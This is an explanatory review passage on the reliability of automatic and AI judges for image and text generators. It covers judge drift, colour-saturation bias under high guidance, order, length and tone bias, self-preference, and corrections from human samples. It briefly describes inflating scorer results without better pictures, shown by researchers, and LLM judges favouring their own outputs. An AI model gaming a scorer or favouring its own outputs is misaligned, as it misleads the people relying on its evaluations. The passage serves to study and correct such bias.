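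However, the auditor, GPT-5.5, was also a model, and it checked only pictures that GenEval had failed. A judge that passed everything would have marked all 227 correct. Including pictures that people had already rejected would have shown how lenient GPT-5.5 was. Adding a second AI judge would help less because, as *The Wording Effect* (2026) warns, AI judges may agree and still miss the same errors.

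### GenEval 2 and its judge

Kamath and colleagues wrote a harder test, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts that each contain three to ten requirements. People judged that the best generator met every requirement of a prompt only 35.8% of the time. For automatic scoring, GenEval 2 has an AI model answer one question per requirement and averages the probabilities the model gives to the right answers. To score whole prompts, it uses the geometric mean, which penalises a single failure more heavily than an ordinary average does. If four probabilities are 0.95 and the fifth is 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.61.

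The new scores rank the generators in nearly the same order as people do, but they are higher. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 5.2 from the software and 2.5 from people, while Gemini scored 44.6 and 31.0. Part of the difference comes from the formula, since a picture with one failure gets 0.61 from the software but zero in the human scoring. The human scores also cover only half of the prompts. Gemini's 44.6 does not mean that 44.6% of its pictures were correct.

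Newer AI judges can also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues tested three Qwen models as judges, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. When asked a single question about the whole prompt, each model agreed well with people about generators older than itself and less well about newer ones. This is better evidence than GenEval's scores that changes in the pictures matter, because the measure of agreement doesn't depend directly on how many pictures are correct. Asking about each requirement separately reduced the decline in agreement, but they warn that the decline could still grow over a longer period.

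*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) still uses the original GenEval's detector. It also reports separate scores from two AI judges on another benchmark, OneIG-Bench, so readers can see whether a gain depends on the judge.

### Scorers that reward saturated colour

Preference-trained scorers can be misled by a single setting of the generator. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two:

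prediction used = prediction without prompt + *g* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Raising the guidance setting *g* makes the picture match the prompt more closely, but very high values produce garish colours and visible flaws.

*Guidance Matters* (February 2026) found that several popular scorers gave higher scores at higher settings even as the pictures got worse. For "An astronaut riding a horse", HPS v2's score rose from 31.5 at a setting of 5.5 to 32.6 at a setting of 20. ImageReward showed the same tendency, but PickScore and a program that predicts aesthetic ratings did not. The researchers attribute the higher scores to strong colour, which the scorers learned to favour from human choices because people often like colourful pictures.

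A developer could therefore raise a score without training a better model. To show this, the researchers designed a guidance method that raised the scores but, in their assessment, did not improve the pictures. They then compared each of eight guidance methods, including their own, with ordinary guidance set to steer the picture equally strongly. All eight won less often than they had against ordinary guidance at its usual default setting. Someone who uses such a scorer to compare generators from different years should match guidance strength in a similar way, or at least report the settings.

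The same kind of scorer can also show a decline that people don't see. Mun and colleagues' method scored lower than the plain generator on ImageReward (1.04 against 1.21) and on a newer version of HPS. But in a blind comparison of visual quality, people had no clear preference. They chose the method's pictures 51.3% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 47.7% to 55.0%).

### Order, length and self-preference

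AI judges that compare two answers may favour one because of its position. Some verdicts also change when the judge sees exactly the same prompt again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted those changes:

order effect = share of verdicts that change after a swap − share that change on a plain repeat

The effect of order was at most 6 in 100 for the five AI models from 2026, compared with 37 in 100 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, also from the older generation. But all eight typed decision models were biased by order, so a tester who switches to them to save money may reintroduce the bias.

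Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found large differences in order bias among 21 judges in March and April 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, although every answer appeared in both positions. Yet its test–retest reliability was 0.99, so its biased choices were almost perfectly consistent. Having a judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias, but requires twice as many judgments.

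Studies disagree on how an answer's length affects software judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handle both pictures and text were more sensitive to length than to order. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 models marked it down so strongly that they sometimes rejected the better answer. The methods also differed, since Norman and colleagues compared existing answers, which differ in content as well as length, while Lukassen and colleagues added padding to one answer.

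Even a constant bias can create a false trend if the outputs change. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for every 100 extra words. If this year's model writes stories 300 words longer than last year's, it will score 0.3 points higher even if the stories are no better. Switching to a judge that penalizes padding could make the same change look like a decline.

Tone may matter even more for fiction. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the general AI models from 2026. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may not have been mistakes.

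A judge may also favour its own outputs, a tendency called self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes this bias as especially worrying because it can directly undermine an evaluation's validity. *MM-JudgeBias* found it in judges of pictures and text, but in *Judging the Judges*, judges' preferences varied and did not always favour their own model families. Using judges from several companies makes it easier to notice when one company's judge scores that company's models unusually high.

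### What agreement with people means

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with experts who had chosen between chatbot answers in MT-Bench. The judges matched the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there were three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). Chance agreement of one third can't fully explain it, since 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78.

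The percentages leave out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa probably includes them. If so, the judges often disagreed with the experts about which answers were equally good. When a benchmark compares two models of similar quality, a judge that picks winners where experts see ties can give one model a lead that reflects only the judge's biases.

A judge's agreement with people on chatbot answers is also weak evidence that it would agree with them on novels or posters. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise correct answers. Lukassen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where the judge stands in for a reader's impression, because tone and style may matter more. For fiction, a tester also has to decide whose impression to match, because in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues,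 writers with literary training and general readers preferred opposite passages.

A high agreement score can also make software look better than people. In the test by Elfatairy and colleagues, the detectors had a kappa of 0.72 with the human majority, while individual raters had 0.66. But the test compared the software with the majority of all three raters, and each rater with just the other two, who form a less reliable standard. The researchers warn that a higher score for the software "does not make it more reliable than a human".

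A made-up example shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose that three people and a program each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority of the three people is right 97.2% of the time, and the program agrees with it on 88% of questions. When one person is compared with the other two, those two disagree on 18% of questions. If a coin toss settles these ties, the person agrees with the result on only 82% of questions. The program seems better by six points, although it is only as accurate as each person.

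Matching the majority can also exaggerate differences in matters of taste. Suppose that 60% of people prefer model A's poster to model B's for every prompt. A judge that always predicts the majority's choice agrees with the majority 100% of the time, whereas two randomly chosen people agree with each other only 52% of the time. But the judge picks A in every comparison, even though 40% of people would choose B. Testers should therefore check whether the judge reproduces the 60–40 split and the split within each group of raters.

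### Judges that change or disappear

Companies can withdraw a judge that runs on their servers, or change it without notice, just as they can with a model under test. Kamath and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which several image benchmarks depend on, and recommend models that anyone can download. For the same reason, Norman and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks. Lukassen and colleagues included only two judges from an earlier study, both of which companies still offered.

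Rescoring the same few hundred saved outputs each month can reveal an unannounced change to the judge. If the average score moves by more than it does between two runs on the same day, the judge or its settings have changed. When a judge has to be replaced, the tester can link the old and new scores by running both judges on the same outputs while the old one is still available, much as when linking two editions of a prompt set. Once the company withdraws the old judge, the tester can only rescore the saved outputs with the new one and discard the old scores.

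A downloaded model avoids these problems but keeps its old faults. If people stop liking glossy pictures, a scorer trained on choices from 2023 will keep rewarding them.

### Using software for volume and people for checks

The evidence supports using software to score large numbers of outputs and having people check a random sample whenever the generators improve noticeably. The sample should include outputs from the newest models, and both passes and failures. If people and software have judged the same sample, the tester can correct the overall score:

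corrected score = software's score on all outputs + (human score on the sample − software's score on the sample)

Suppose the software passes 75% of 10,000 pictures. In a random sample of 300, people pass 93% and the software passes 75.5%. The corrected score is 75 + (93 − 75.5), or 92.5%.

This improves on using the human sample alone only if the software is wrong rarely enough. The score from the 300 human verdicts alone has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the software wrongly fails 2% of all the pictures and wrongly passes 1%, the corrected score has a standard error of about 1.0 point, so the software helps. If it wrongly fails 19% and wrongly passes 1.5%, as it might in the example, the standard error rises to about 2.4 points. The tester would then do better to report the human score alone until someone fixes the software.

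Checks of a software judge are more useful if they show which part of it failed. For *SANEval* (2026), four experts examined the objects that an automatic image scorer had marked and found 3.42% of the marks wrong. They traced each error either to the object detector or to the AI models that interpreted its results, for example by deciding whether a "seabird" counts as an albatross. A tester who knows the source of an error can replace only that part and rescore the saved pictures. But people also need to look at the whole picture, because checking the marked objects doesn't reveal the ones the detector missed.
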